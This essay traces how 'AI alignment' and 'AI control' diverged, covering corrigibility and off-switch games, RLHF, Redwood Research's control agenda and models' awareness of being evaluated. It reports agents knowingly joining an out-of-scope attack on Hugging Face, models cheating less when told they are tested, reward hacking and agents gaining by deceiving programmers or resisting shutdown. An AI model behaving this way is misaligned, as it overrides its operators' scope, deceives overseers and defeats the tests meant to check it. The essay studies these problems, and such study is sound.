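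In a postscript to *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano writes that "alignment" and "the control problem" differ slightly in meaning. The control problem is coping with the possibility that an AI will have different preferences from its operator. Alignment is one approach to that problem, "avoiding the preference divergence altogether", and so excludes techniques like putting the AI in a really secure box. Christiano adds that there seemed to be "a tentative consensus" in favour of this approach.

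The exclusion was partly an accident. Christiano later wrote that he had probably misunderstood what Bensinger intended, and that his own definition was narrower than the one in the emails mainly because it left out things like boxing. A compromise definition from the discussion would have covered both aligning an AI's incentives and "mitigating the effects of misalignment".

A newcomer reading about the control problem in 2014 would have found boxes, tripwires and motives in the same chapter, while one who read Christiano's narrower definition in 2018 would have found only motives. Someone who invented a good way to get useful work out of a hostile AI would have had trouble describing it, because Christiano's readers had learned to use "AI control" for something close to alignment. A few researchers kept the terms separate. *Don't call it AI alignment*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism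 Forum, quotes a definition that reserves "AI control" for approaches that keep people able to control AI systems or restrict what those systems can do.

Still, the narrowing did not end anyone's project. Christiano said that essentially all of MIRI's work fitted his definition, and he knew of nothing outside it that MIRI felt strongly about. The consensus against relying on boxes was older than the definition, but newcomers who had never heard the arguments against boxes could pick up that consensus from the definition.

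### How the word spread

Many newcomers were about to enter the field. In April 2018, the month of Christiano's post, the researcher Rohin Shah started the *Alignment Newsletter*, a regular digest of new research. The Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss their work, took its name in July. OpenAI formed an alignment team, and DeepMind published papers on alignment.

Wikipedia's editors followed in April 2020, replacing "motivation control" with "alignment". There the word named only one half of Bostrom's division, motivation selection, while elsewhere it was becoming the name of the whole subject. That August, according to Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment*, an editor called the article on Friendly AI very out of date and suggested rewriting it under a new name and moving much of the old content to a history section. In October the writer Brian Christian brought the word to a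 general audience with his book *The Alignment Problem*.

Russell did much to start this shift but never settled on the word "alignment". In 2015 he, Daniel Dewey and the physicist Max Tegmark set out research priorities for "robust and beneficial" AI, dividing the technical work into verification, validity, security and control. Verification concerns whether engineers have built a system correctly, and validity concerns whether they have built the right system. Security covers manipulation by outsiders, and control covers whether people can still correct a wrongly built system once it is running. Unlike Christiano's definition, this scheme includes work that begins after alignment has failed.

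In slides two years later, Russell (2017) called for "provably beneficial systems" and used "value alignment" as a heading for ways of learning what people value. His book *Human Compatible* came out in 2019, a year after the Alignment Forum opened, but its subtitle was *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2020) valued the book partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing a book about, a role Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had filled before.

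But Russell's solution was still to build machines that are uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from human behaviour, which is alignment research. He used "problem of control" in Bostrom's broad sense. "Alignment" had clearly become the standard term among specialists, but Russell's example shows that a researcher could return to the older word and continue the same work.

### Broad or narrow?

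Specialists who adopted the word "alignment" disagreed about what it meant. Defenders of the broad definition, in which alignment covers everything needed for advanced AI to turn out well, pointed out that MIRI had used the word publicly before Christiano redefined it. They also worried that if Christiano said he was fairly optimistic about alignment, a reader who knew the broad definition might conclude that the whole problem of making AI go well was nearly solved.

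Their more substantial argument was that an AI could try hard to help and still cause a catastrophe. Christiano himself listed some cases to test where the boundary lay. An AI under pressure from competitors might make a binding agreement with a rival AI, and its operators would eventually regret the agreement. It might give in to someone who credibly threatens to blow up the world. It might fail to understand consciousness and run simulations that contain a terrible amount of suffering. One participant counted every case as an alignment failure and thought a well-meaning AI would make a mistake like these by default.

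Christiano did not count these problems as part of alignment. He argued that people would face them whether or not they built AI, and that the techniques for solving them probably have little to do with the techniques for building an AI that won't kill everyone. He also thought that a well-meaning AI could avoid many of the mistakes by asking first, because noticing that a permanent agreement is a big deal takes far less sophistication than knowing which permanent agreements are good.

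He thought the broad definition was "extremely bad" because it ruled out so little. Nearly everyone who works on AI believes their work helps it produce good outcomes, so even people who simply make AI more capable could say they work on alignment. The wider goal also already had a name, "beneficial AI". He disputed the history too. MIRI's first definition was about systems that pursue beneficial goals, and its writers constantly talked about pointing an AI in the right direction, which is a metaphor about motives.

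Christiano's narrow definition is more useful, because a research field needs to be able to say that some work falls outside it. But the broad side was right about the confusion, which has lasted. *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term* proposes replacing the word with "aimability", for getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, and "goalcraft", for choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. It argues that almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. Neither word has caught on. *Value Alignment*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Hu (2026), still offers students several interpretations. An aligned AI might do what people really intend, what they really prefer, what would be in their best interest, or what is morally right.

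Nearly all of this dispute was about the boundary between alignment and ethics. The boundary between alignment and containment got much less attention, though that was the one Christiano's postscript had moved. When it came up in April 2018, he and the others discussing it more or less settled on a definition that included boxing: either make the AI try to do the right thing, or cope with the problems that arise when it tries to do the wrong thing. They also agreed mostly not to worry about the difference, because in practice both definitions covered much the same problems.

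## What research did the alignment framing bring forward?

If the danger is a machine with the wrong objective, the natural research question is how to give it the right one. From 2014 onwards, several groups built research programmes around this question. They disagreed about method and gave people very different roles. MIRI's programme involved a programmer who might one day press a shutdown button. By 2022, OpenAI was using 40 contractors to rank a language model's answers.

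### Agent foundations and corrigibility

MIRI started furthest from existing software. In its agenda, Soares and Fallenstein's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, it asked how to design an agent that reliably pursues a goal, how to keep the agent's errors correctable and how to specify the goal. It approached these questions through mathematics, including decision theory, which studies what makes a choice rational, and logical uncertainty, which concerns how to reason about a mathematical statement that nobody has yet proved or disproved. MIRI explained that little was known about how smarter-than-human systems would work, so it concentrated on basic concepts and theory that engineers could use later.

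MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers for the agenda. The one most directly about control, *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015), assumes that programmers will probably get a complicated goal wrong at the first attempt. With ordinary software, they can stop the program and fix it. But a sufficiently intelligent agent has a reason to resist this, the same reason Russell gave for a machine to keep itself running.

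The paper studies the crudest kind of correction, a shutdown button. It looks for a utility function, a numerical score for outcomes that the agent tries to maximise, that would meet five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It does not try to stop anyone from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause someone else to press it.
4. Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
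5. Otherwise, it does its normal job as well as it can.

The obvious approach is to score the agent on its normal job if nobody presses the button, and to give it a fixed score *c* for shutting down if somebody does. Suppose, for illustration, that the normal job is worth 10 and that there is a 50% chance of a press. The agent could spend 1 unit of its work on deceiving the programmers, which would cut the chance of a press to 10%. Or it could spend 1 unit on alarming them, which would raise the chance to 90%. Its options are worth:

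behave normally: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*c* = 5 + 0.5*c*

deceive the programmers: 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*c* = 8.1 + 0.1*c*

alarm the programmers: 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*c* = 0.9 + 0.9*c*

If *c* is below 7.75, the agent does better by deception than by behaving normally. If *c* is above 10.25, it does better by frightening its programmers into switching it off, perhaps by doing something harmful on purpose. Setting *c* to 10, the most that the agent could get from its normal job, removes both incentives and makes the agent indifferent to the button.

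Indifference is a weak kind of safety, because an agent that gains nothing from a working button has no reason to repair a broken one or to make sure that the agents it builds have buttons too. Soares and colleagues found no utility function that met all five requirements. Ten years later, *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proved that no single reward function can meet them across a broad class of situations in which an agent can switch itself off or tamper with its own reward. The paper instead uses several reward functions in strict order of priority, so that the ones for safety act as hard limits before the one for the task is considered.

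*Corrigibility* also explains why many alignment researchers disliked containment. It argues that if designers added a penalty for deception to an agent's goal, the agent would look for ways to mislead people that the penalty did not cover. The paper points out that nobody fixes a toaster design that burns the bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil. It says it is unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot". This is good advice for someone designing an agent from scratch, but much less help to a company that has already trained a model and cannot tell whether it wants to resist.

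### The off-switch game

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes three ways to stop an agent from resisting shutdown. Designers can make it indifferent to shutdown, make it act as though shutdown will never happen, or make it uncertain about its own goal. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at Berkeley took the third approach.

Alignment researchers asked how a machine could pursue a person's goal without knowing it in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined the value alignment problem mathematically as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward, which depends on what the person wants, but at first only the person knows what that is. The robot can treat everything the person does as evidence about the goal. Under the best joint strategies, the person teaches and the robot actively tries to learn.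 Researchers now often call such games assistance games.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to shutdown. A robot considering an action can act at once, bypassing the person, or switch itself off. It can also defer, telling the person what it plans to do and letting them decide whether to switch it off.

Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is then worth

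0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

and switching off is worth 0. If the person always judges correctly, they will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The robot does best by leaving its off switch alone, because the person knows something that the robot can learn only by asking. This holds even though the robot gives no special weight to human authority.

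People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, they will sometimes block a good action and sometimes allow a bad one. Deferring is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only if *e* is below 0.4. If the person is wrong half the time, leaving the switch on has an expected value of 1, so the robot would do better to disable it and act.

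The robot's confidence matters just as much. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the action being good. Acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and deferring is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so deferring beats acting only when

*e* < 1 − *p*

Deferring is better than acting only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be wrong by acting. This is easy at *p* = 0.6, but at *p* = 0.99 the person must make fewer than one mistake in a hundred. If the robot is certain, deferring is worse than acting when the person might make a mistake, and only as good when the person never does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which a robot that is sure what the person wants has a reason to keep deferring only if the person is perfectly rational.

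People would sometimes want a machine that its user cannot switch off. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger a big red off switch. Designers also cannot make the machine as uncertain as possible, because a machine with no idea what people want is not much use to them. But the safety of the arrangement depends on the machine's confidence being justified, because a machine that is wrongly certain of what people want will not let its operators switch it off.

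The calculation above uses one fixed error rate, but the paper assumes that people err mostly when little is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the result to arbitrary beliefs and kinds of human error. Carey (2017) questioned the setup in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, showing that a programmer's mistake in specifying the machine's range of possible goals can remove its incentive to obey. Carey wanted shutdown to depend on something engineers could check more easily, such as one small module.

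MIRI had a more basic objection, which Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* sets out. An uncertain AI might compare being switched off with avoiding shutdown, learning as much as possible about what people want, and then acting on what it has learned. Once it has nothing more to learn, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it may resist shutdown now. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) presents the argument as MIRI's attempt to persuade Russell's group that their research programme would not work.

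Defenders of assistance games answer that an AI that has correctly learned what people want does not need an off switch. That is true, and Arbital accepts it. But many researchers wanted corrigibility in case the learning process was set up badly. Uncertainty does not protect against this, because a badly designed learner will end up confident in the wrong answer.

Russell and several younger colleagues later found a problem even when the AI has exactly the right goal. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows. In their example, an assistant has some code for deleting files. Only the person knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. Each combination is equally likely, and running the code has these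 values:

| | Code for old version | Code for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs old version | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best policy is to refuse on the old version and agree on the new one, which is worth 1 on average. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The person is therefore better off when the assistant sometimes acts without asking, even though the person is perfectly rational. Garber and colleagues also found that giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication between the two, can make the AI defer less.

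Assistance games therefore explain when a machine that shares a person's goal will accept correction, and those conditions are fairly narrow. Because the games assume a shared goal, they offer no protection against a machine that has a different one.

### From theory to machine learning

In the same month that the first assistance-game paper appeared, Amodei and colleagues described safety problems that researchers could start testing on existing systems. They argued that talk of superintelligence was unnecessary for this and could make the discussion less precise. Amodei and colleagues illustrated their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

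| Problem | What the robot might do | Source of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest route | Wrong objective |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its own vision so that it sees no mess | Wrong objective |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone because it can rarely ask whether an item is rubbish | Right objective, but too costly to check often |
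| Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket to see what happens | Harmful experiments during learning |
| Distributional shift | Use office habits on a factory floor | Situations unlike its training |

People play different roles in reducing side effects and in scalable oversight. For side effects, a designer writes or trains a general penalty for disturbing things, so nobody has to list every object the robot should leave alone. For scalable oversight, a person answers occasional questions, and the robot has to make good use of those few answers.

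*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the machine-learning agenda that Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues wrote for MIRI, surveyed eight topics and divided the work into specifying goals and tolerating errors in them. One topic was how to build a system that stops when a task is done well enough, instead of using ever more resources to perfect it. Another was how to train a system to act in ways that help an overseer assess its work. The two lists overlapped, partly because Christiano helped to write one and his conversations with MIRI influenced the other. But MIRI wanted much stronger guarantees, such as that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain point, and it chose topics with less existing research to build on.

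### Learning a goal from human judgements

If nobody can write down the right objective, a machine might learn it from people's reactions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that this works for simulated robots and Atari games. A person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chooses the better one. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. The agent then trains to get a high score from the reward model, while new comparisons keep improving that model.

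The method assumes that people are more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If the reward model gives the clips totals of *R*₁ and *R*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers clip 1 is

exp(*R*₁) / (exp(*R*₁) + exp(*R*₂))

Equal totals give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 1 gives about 73%. When a person chooses an option to which the model gave a low probability, training adjusts the model. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person is choosing at random, since people occasionally make mistakes even when the answer is obvious.

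The person needs to recognise good behaviour but not to demonstrate it. Contractors typically took three to five seconds per comparison, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. People had to judge less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Christiano and colleagues noted that their method could count as an assistance game in which the person can only state preferences. However, the method omits the agent's uncertainty about its goal, which made the off switch safe. The trained agent maximises the current estimate of the reward as if it were the real goal, and nothing in the training makes it treat human intervention as evidence about what it should do.

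*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research programme for DeepMind based on this method. The aim was to create agents that do what their users intend, and the paper proposed to separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. The plan assumes that machines can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it.

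The plan extended well beyond simple tasks such as teaching a robot to do backflips. Leike and colleagues listed resisting shutdown and breaking out of containment among the faults that a correct reward function should remove. On this view, an AI tries to escape because its goal is badly specified, so the remedy is a better goal, and stronger containment would leave the cause in place. Researchers who start from control treat the same behaviors as attempts that safeguards have to defeat.

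For tasks that are too hard for a person to judge unaided, *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposes training AI helpers in the same way. A person who wants an AI to write a fantasy novel would have to read every draft, but simpler AIs could summarise the plot, check the spelling and follow how the characters develop. With their help, the person could train the novel-writing AI, which could then help to judge something harder. This is one form of scalable oversight. The person does a smaller share of the checking at each stage, and the paper leaves open whether small mistakes would grow from one stage to the next.

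The paper calls reward hacking possibly the greatest weakness of the approach. In one Atari experiment, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The score from the reward model kept rising while the real game score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model wrongly scored highly.

### How alignment became a product technique

GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, which is a different task from following instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train GPT-3 to follow instructions, working mostly with requests from OpenAI's customers. Contractors first wrote examples of good answers, and the model learned to imitate them. They then ranked several of the model's answers to the same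 request, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the researchers trained the language model to produce answers that the reward model scored highly.

The contractors preferred InstructGPT to a GPT-3 model of the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the GPT-3 with 175 billion. InstructGPT made things up about half as often (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come entirely from the supplied text. It also produced about 25% less toxic text when told to be respectful, but showed no significant improvement on tests of bias. The new training made it worse at some standard language tasks, which the paper calls an "alignment tax", but mixing in some of GPT-3's original training removed most of the loss.

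This result was very valuable to a company selling access to a language model, because a cheap round of training did more for customers than making the model a hundred times bigger. OpenAI used similar training for ChatGPT later that year, and RLHF became a standard step in making chatbots.

The meaning of "alignment" changed along with the technique. Ouyang and colleagues described GPT-3 as not aligned with its users because its answers could be untruthful, toxic or unhelpful. Alignment in this sense is a matter of degree, and a company can measure it with a survey. The paper directly continued the earlier work of Christiano and Leike, who were among its authors, and its use of the word fits the idea of doing what the user wants. But Christiano's definition concerned what an AI is trying to do, while the contractors could see only what the model had written. A model that hid its goals and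 gave excellent answers would have done very well in the survey.

The paper said that the procedure aligned the model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers, and not with "human values" in any broader sense. In everyday use, people largely dropped that qualification and came to call a model "aligned" if it was helpful and polite and refused dangerous requests.

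### Training for alignment in 2026

Companies still use human comparisons in 2026, but they now set out much of the behaviour they want in documents. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles and a model uses it to criticise answers and choose between them, which provides feedback for training. A model specification is a longer document that describes how a model should behave and whose instructions take priority when they conflict. OpenAI publishes one called the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Character training tries to give a model general traits such as honesty or curiosity, in the hope that a model with a good character will behave well in situations that no rule covers.

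The human role has therefore changed again. In 2022, contractors judged individual answers. Now the few people who write the principles have the most influence, and models apply those principles to far more cases than contractors could ever read. Relying on written principles brings back an old problem from the literature on direct specification, because any document leaves gaps. However, a model trained on human writing can fill many of them sensibly.

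Recent tests suggest that models often understand what people want and do something else. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR into how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents recognised that nobody had intended the attack, but took part anyway. One noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then reasoned that the task was otherwise impossible and that its peers were doing it. Leike and colleagues had assumed that machines could learn people's intentions. These agents had apparently learned them, but that did not stop them from joining the attack.

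Other results make good test scores harder to interpret. In one 2026 experiment that Großmann cites, models trained on descriptions of safety tests refused more harmful requests on such tests, so a high score may partly reflect familiarity with the tests. In another, researchers could remove the safety training of openly available models fairly easily. Großmann and several co-authors argue elsewhere that training with rewards may teach a model to comply only under certain conditions, such as when it might be caught, without giving it a lasting norm. The evidence does not show how often this happens, but it is the possibility that watching behaviour is least able to rule out.

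### Did alignment work speed up commercial AI?

Some people in AI safety think that RLHF, the field's most successful technique, did harm. Researchers developed it out of concern about advanced AI, and companies used it to make models that people would pay for. Better products attracted investment, which brought more powerful models sooner and left less time to make them safe. On this view, calling the work "alignment" hid that much of it was product development.

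The history supports the first part of this complaint. InstructGPT's results leave little doubt that alignment training made language models more useful. This was also deliberate, because Leike and colleagues wanted aligned agents to cost no more and perform no worse than others, so that nobody would have a reason to build unaligned ones. Companies will be tempted to drop a safety method that makes their products worse, as Vinge had warned in 1993.

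It is harder to say how much RLHF accelerated AI. Companies already wanted models that could follow instructions and would probably have found a way to train them, though perhaps a year or two later. The complaint that safety research accelerates AI also applies to control research, because a company that can safely use a model it does not trust can sell more of that model's work.

Whether the technique did more good than harm depends mainly on whether it will still work on much more capable systems. If scalable oversight can keep raters able to recognise a good answer, the technique's early commercial success gave researchers years of practice with a method that matters. Otherwise, that success sped up AI development in return for systems that were only more polite. A polite machine may not explain how to control it, as I. J. Good's docile machine would have.

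### Is alignment the wrong goal?

Großmann, a researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, criticized alignment more broadly in a November 2026 paper. It argues that alignment is ill-defined, that nobody can solve it in general, and that solving it would not make society safe.

Großmann thinks people must decide beforehand what an AI should be aligned with, because judging alignment by consequences relies on hindsight. Suppose an AI in 2000 had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and transformers later did terrible damage. Judged by consequences, that AI would be misaligned even if it did exactly what its makers reasonably wanted. But deciding beforehand is difficult because people disagree about values and change their minds, and AI systems may themselves influence what people come to value.

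One reply is to align AI with principles chosen through a fair process, so that nobody has to find the single correct set of values. Großmann considers this an improvement but points out that people would then have to agree on what is fair. Intent alignment is a better answer, because it depends only on what a particular operator wants. That can also be vague, but some cases are still clear. During the attack on Hugging Face, for example, the agent itself could tell that it was outside the intended scope.

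Großmann draws on computer science to argue that alignment is unsolvable. For some kinds of AI system, no procedure can decide in every case whether the system meets a given standard, and for others every known procedure could take impossibly long. Testing can't settle the question either, because a finite number of tests cannot cover an unlimited range of situations. Rare failures also add up, so a model that fails once in a million uses will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

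These results concern the worst case, as the paper acknowledges. Programmers cannot verify every possible program either, but they can write particular programs in a form they can verify. Some researchers hope to do something similar for AI by combining a model of the world, a precise safety requirement and an automatic checker. Großmann replies that such a guarantee is only as good as the model of the world, which is a serious limitation for an AI that acts in an open environment. Still, much alignment research never aimed at perfection. Leike and colleagues wanted enough confidence to say that new systems were more aligned than current ones. How much a thousand failures matter also depends on what they are, since a thousand rude answers would be tolerable but one successful theft of a model's weights might not be.

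The claim that alignment is insufficient is the most convincing of the three. Großmann cites a 2026 study of models trained to follow Claude's constitution, in which groups of models achieved business goals more effectively than single models but scored worse on ethical criteria. An aligned AI could also give a small hacking group a series of explanations that are each harmless but together make an attack possible. Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies of groups established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned initially, so they show only that current safety training does not carry over to groups.

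Most alignment researchers could accept this conclusion. Christiano's narrow definition deliberately left out many of the problems that a well-meaning AI might cause or fail to solve. The argument is stronger against people who use the broad definition, or who talk as if everything will be fine once alignment is solved. Großmann quotes a 2026 statement by MIRI that AI development should stop "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". Strictly, this makes a solution necessary, not sufficient, but it does treat alignment as a problem that somebody could finish solving.

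None of this favours control over alignment. Großmann includes monitoring among the things that cannot be guaranteed, because in general no program can decide whether an action by a sufficiently complex system will cause harm, and agents that know they are being watched are harder to monitor. Over enough attacks, a monitor that misses one in a million is likely to let some through, just as a model that fails once in a million uses is likely to fail if it is used widely enough.

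## Why did control return as a research agenda?

When Redwood Research published its first paper on AI control in December 2023, the idea had a poor reputation among the people most worried about AI, as Redwood admitted when it made the full argument in an essay the next month. Machine-learning researchers, on first hearing that AI might take over, often replied that people would keep it under control. They seldom considered that a hostile AI would hide its aims, cooperate with other AIs and work against its restraints. Redwood agreed that such replies failed, but argued that AI companies could still restrain a hostile model for a limited period. It said this would take a lot of effort but no scientific breakthrough, and deserved at least about as much investment as alignment.

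### What good behaviour can prove

OpenAI's contractors could judge InstructGPT only by its answers. Redwood thought every alignment test then available had much the same weakness, because a model planning Bostrom's treacherous turn could pass it.

Suppose that developers see a 10% chance that a new model is scheming, and that a model with good motives always passes their test. If a scheming model passes with probability *b*, then the chance that a model is scheming, given that it has passed, is

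0.1*b* / (0.1*b* + 0.9)

If schemers pass a test only one time in five, a pass lowers the chance that a model is a schemer from 10% to about 2%. If they always recognise the test and behave well, the chance stays at 10% however many times the test is repeated. The forum overview *where we are on evaluation awareness* makes a similar point, that a passing model could be any of the possible models that look the same under that test, some of which may behave differently in real use.

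Looking inside a model for its motives might one day show whether it is scheming, but Redwood knew of no technique in early 2024 that could. Redwood was confident only about models too weak to scheme, and it counted GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, among them. Companies would have to treat much more capable models as untrusted, even with no evidence against them.

Redwood borrowed this attitude from computer security. A company that takes security seriously cannot ensure that none of its employees is secretly working for someone else, so it assumes that a few might be and limits the damage they could do. Similarly, a bank can require two signatures on a large payment without understanding what makes people honest.

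### From motives to abilities

A company that assumes its model may be hostile still has to find out whether the model could defeat the safeguards. That depends on what the model can do, which AI companies had some practice testing. METR, for instance, had investigated whether GPT-4 and Claude 2 could keep themselves running and spread without human help. In a control test, people play the part of a hostile model and look for ways past the safeguards. Redwood regards tests like METR's as a special case of control tests, in which there are no safeguards to defeat.

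*Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness*, a paper from Google DeepMind, applies the same reasoning to weaker models. Its tests measure whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and reason about getting around oversight. A model that fails them very likely could not scheme successfully, so the company can build a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, without knowing the model's motives. This argument does not apply to a later model that passes the tests. For that model, the company needs safeguards that would work against a capable schemer.

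Abilities are easier to test than motives, but the tests can still be wrong, because a scheming model might hide an ability or be more inventive than the people imitating it. Redwood guessed that if a company's tests put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the true figure would be more like 5% to 20%. If there were a 10% chance that the model was scheming, the overall risk would then be between 0.5% and 2%, while the tests would have suggested it was below 0.1%. Still, developers can fix the gaps that ability tests reveal and test again, whereas a motive test that every schemer passes gives them nothing to fix.

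Redwood also chose a modest standard of success. Safeguards work if developers catch a model attempting something terrible in time to stop it. The attempt would give developers the clear evidence of misalignment they had lacked, and Redwood thought it would make them far more likely to shut the model down. The safeguards therefore have to last only until developers first catch a model. This relies on developers reacting sensibly, which a test of safeguards cannot measure.

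### Useful before uncontrollable

The plan works only if AI abilities arrive in a convenient order. Redwood described three levels:

- A **very dangerous** AI could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures.
- A **transformatively useful** AI could greatly reduce the risk from later AIs, probably by speeding up research and some other work by a factor of perhaps 30.
- An **uncontrollable** AI is so good at evading safeguards, or at sabotaging the tests of them, that keeping it under control is not feasible.

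Redwood expected companies to build AIs that were both dangerous and useful before they built uncontrollable ones. It expected danger and usefulness to arrive together because they require similar skills, such as making complicated plans and writing software. To become uncontrollable, an AI would probably need to far exceed human ability in one of a few areas, chiefly hacking and persuasion. Redwood thought that skill in these areas would rise roughly in line with general ability, so a model would be useful for research well before it became an unstoppable hacker. It acknowledged that it based this view on a small number of existing models. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 cast a little doubt on the assumption about hacking.

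Even without such extreme skills, a model might get past every safeguard that a company could afford. Redwood was optimistic that this would not happen, but found its optimism hard to justify briefly because it came from working through many cases and imagining the model's position. A scheming model would know little about the defences and could not practise against them, and one mistake might give it away.

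How much could people do with an AI that is useful but still controllable? Redwood offered a calculation. Suppose that making all earlier research obsolete would take 30 years at today's speed, and that setting up the safeguards takes 3 months. An AI that speeds up research 30 times would finish in

30 years / 30 + 3 months = 15 months

An AI that speeds up the research 3,000 times would finish it in less than four days, but people would still need the 3 months. The more powerful AI would save about a year but might be much more dangerous, so a company that can spare the year has a good reason not to build it.

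It is less clear whether anyone could spare that much time. Redwood expected the leading companies to be one to three years ahead of less careful rivals, and a one-year lead is shorter than 15 months. It also warned that a company developing AI as fast as possible might have an uncontrollable model less than a year after its first transformatively useful one. Redwood thus accepted that control is a stopgap, as Bostrom's readers had argued about containment. It expected companies to need aligned models eventually, but it contributed a new plan for using the time before then.

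### How the agenda differed from the sealed box

Writers before 2014 had imagined an adversary that nobody could build or study. Redwood's adversary was a large language model somewhat more capable than the ones companies were already selling. Researchers could run such models thousands of times and retrain them, so for the first time they could do experiments. In its first paper, Redwood tested safeguards in a simple programming setting and reported that some made the work substantially safer than simpler precautions did, with little loss of performance.

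The older papers mostly examined whether the box would hold, and by that standard a box that let nothing out would have done very well. Redwood measured both safety and how much useful work a company could get from the model. *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a forum discussion of the agenda, lists usefulness as the secondary aim after safety, but a company that wanted only safety could leave the model switched off.

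MIRI's rule had been that no long-term solution should depend on an AI failing to think of some strategy, but control does depend on this. Redwood could accept that because it wanted a solution only for a few years and for AIs within a limited range of ability, and because it proposed to measure whether the model was likely to find such a strategy. Yudkowsky had rejected safeguards in 2001 because he thought AIs might improve far beyond human level very quickly. By 2023 AI had been improving in visible steps for several years, which made an intermediate period seem more worth planning for.

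### Models that suspect a test

In early 2024 there was little direct evidence that a model would recognise a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, recalled in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that he first saw this happen spontaneously in Claude Sonnet 3.7, which remarked on being in a test perhaps 1% or 2% of the time. The rate later reached 20.6%. By 2026, according to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Apollo could not fully complete its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was so aware of being tested.

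The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has since reported a much higher figure in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. AISI's earlier *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 was occasionally unsure whether it was in a safety test but rarely certain that it was. These results come from different tests and do not form a single trend. The 96% figure also counts cases where the model considered that it might be in an evaluation, which does not mean it believed that it was.

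A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters for safety only if it changes what the model does, as it apparently did for one recent model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, a task that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls the results very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously.

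Anthropic's own audits, which examine a model's internal processing as well as its words, linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

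A model may also respond to a test without mentioning it. *Models That Know How Evaluations Are Designed Score Safer* (2026) found that models scored as safer after training on descriptions of tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that these models did so without expressing any awareness of a test. Developers therefore cannot conclude that a model is not responding to a test because it doesn't mention one.

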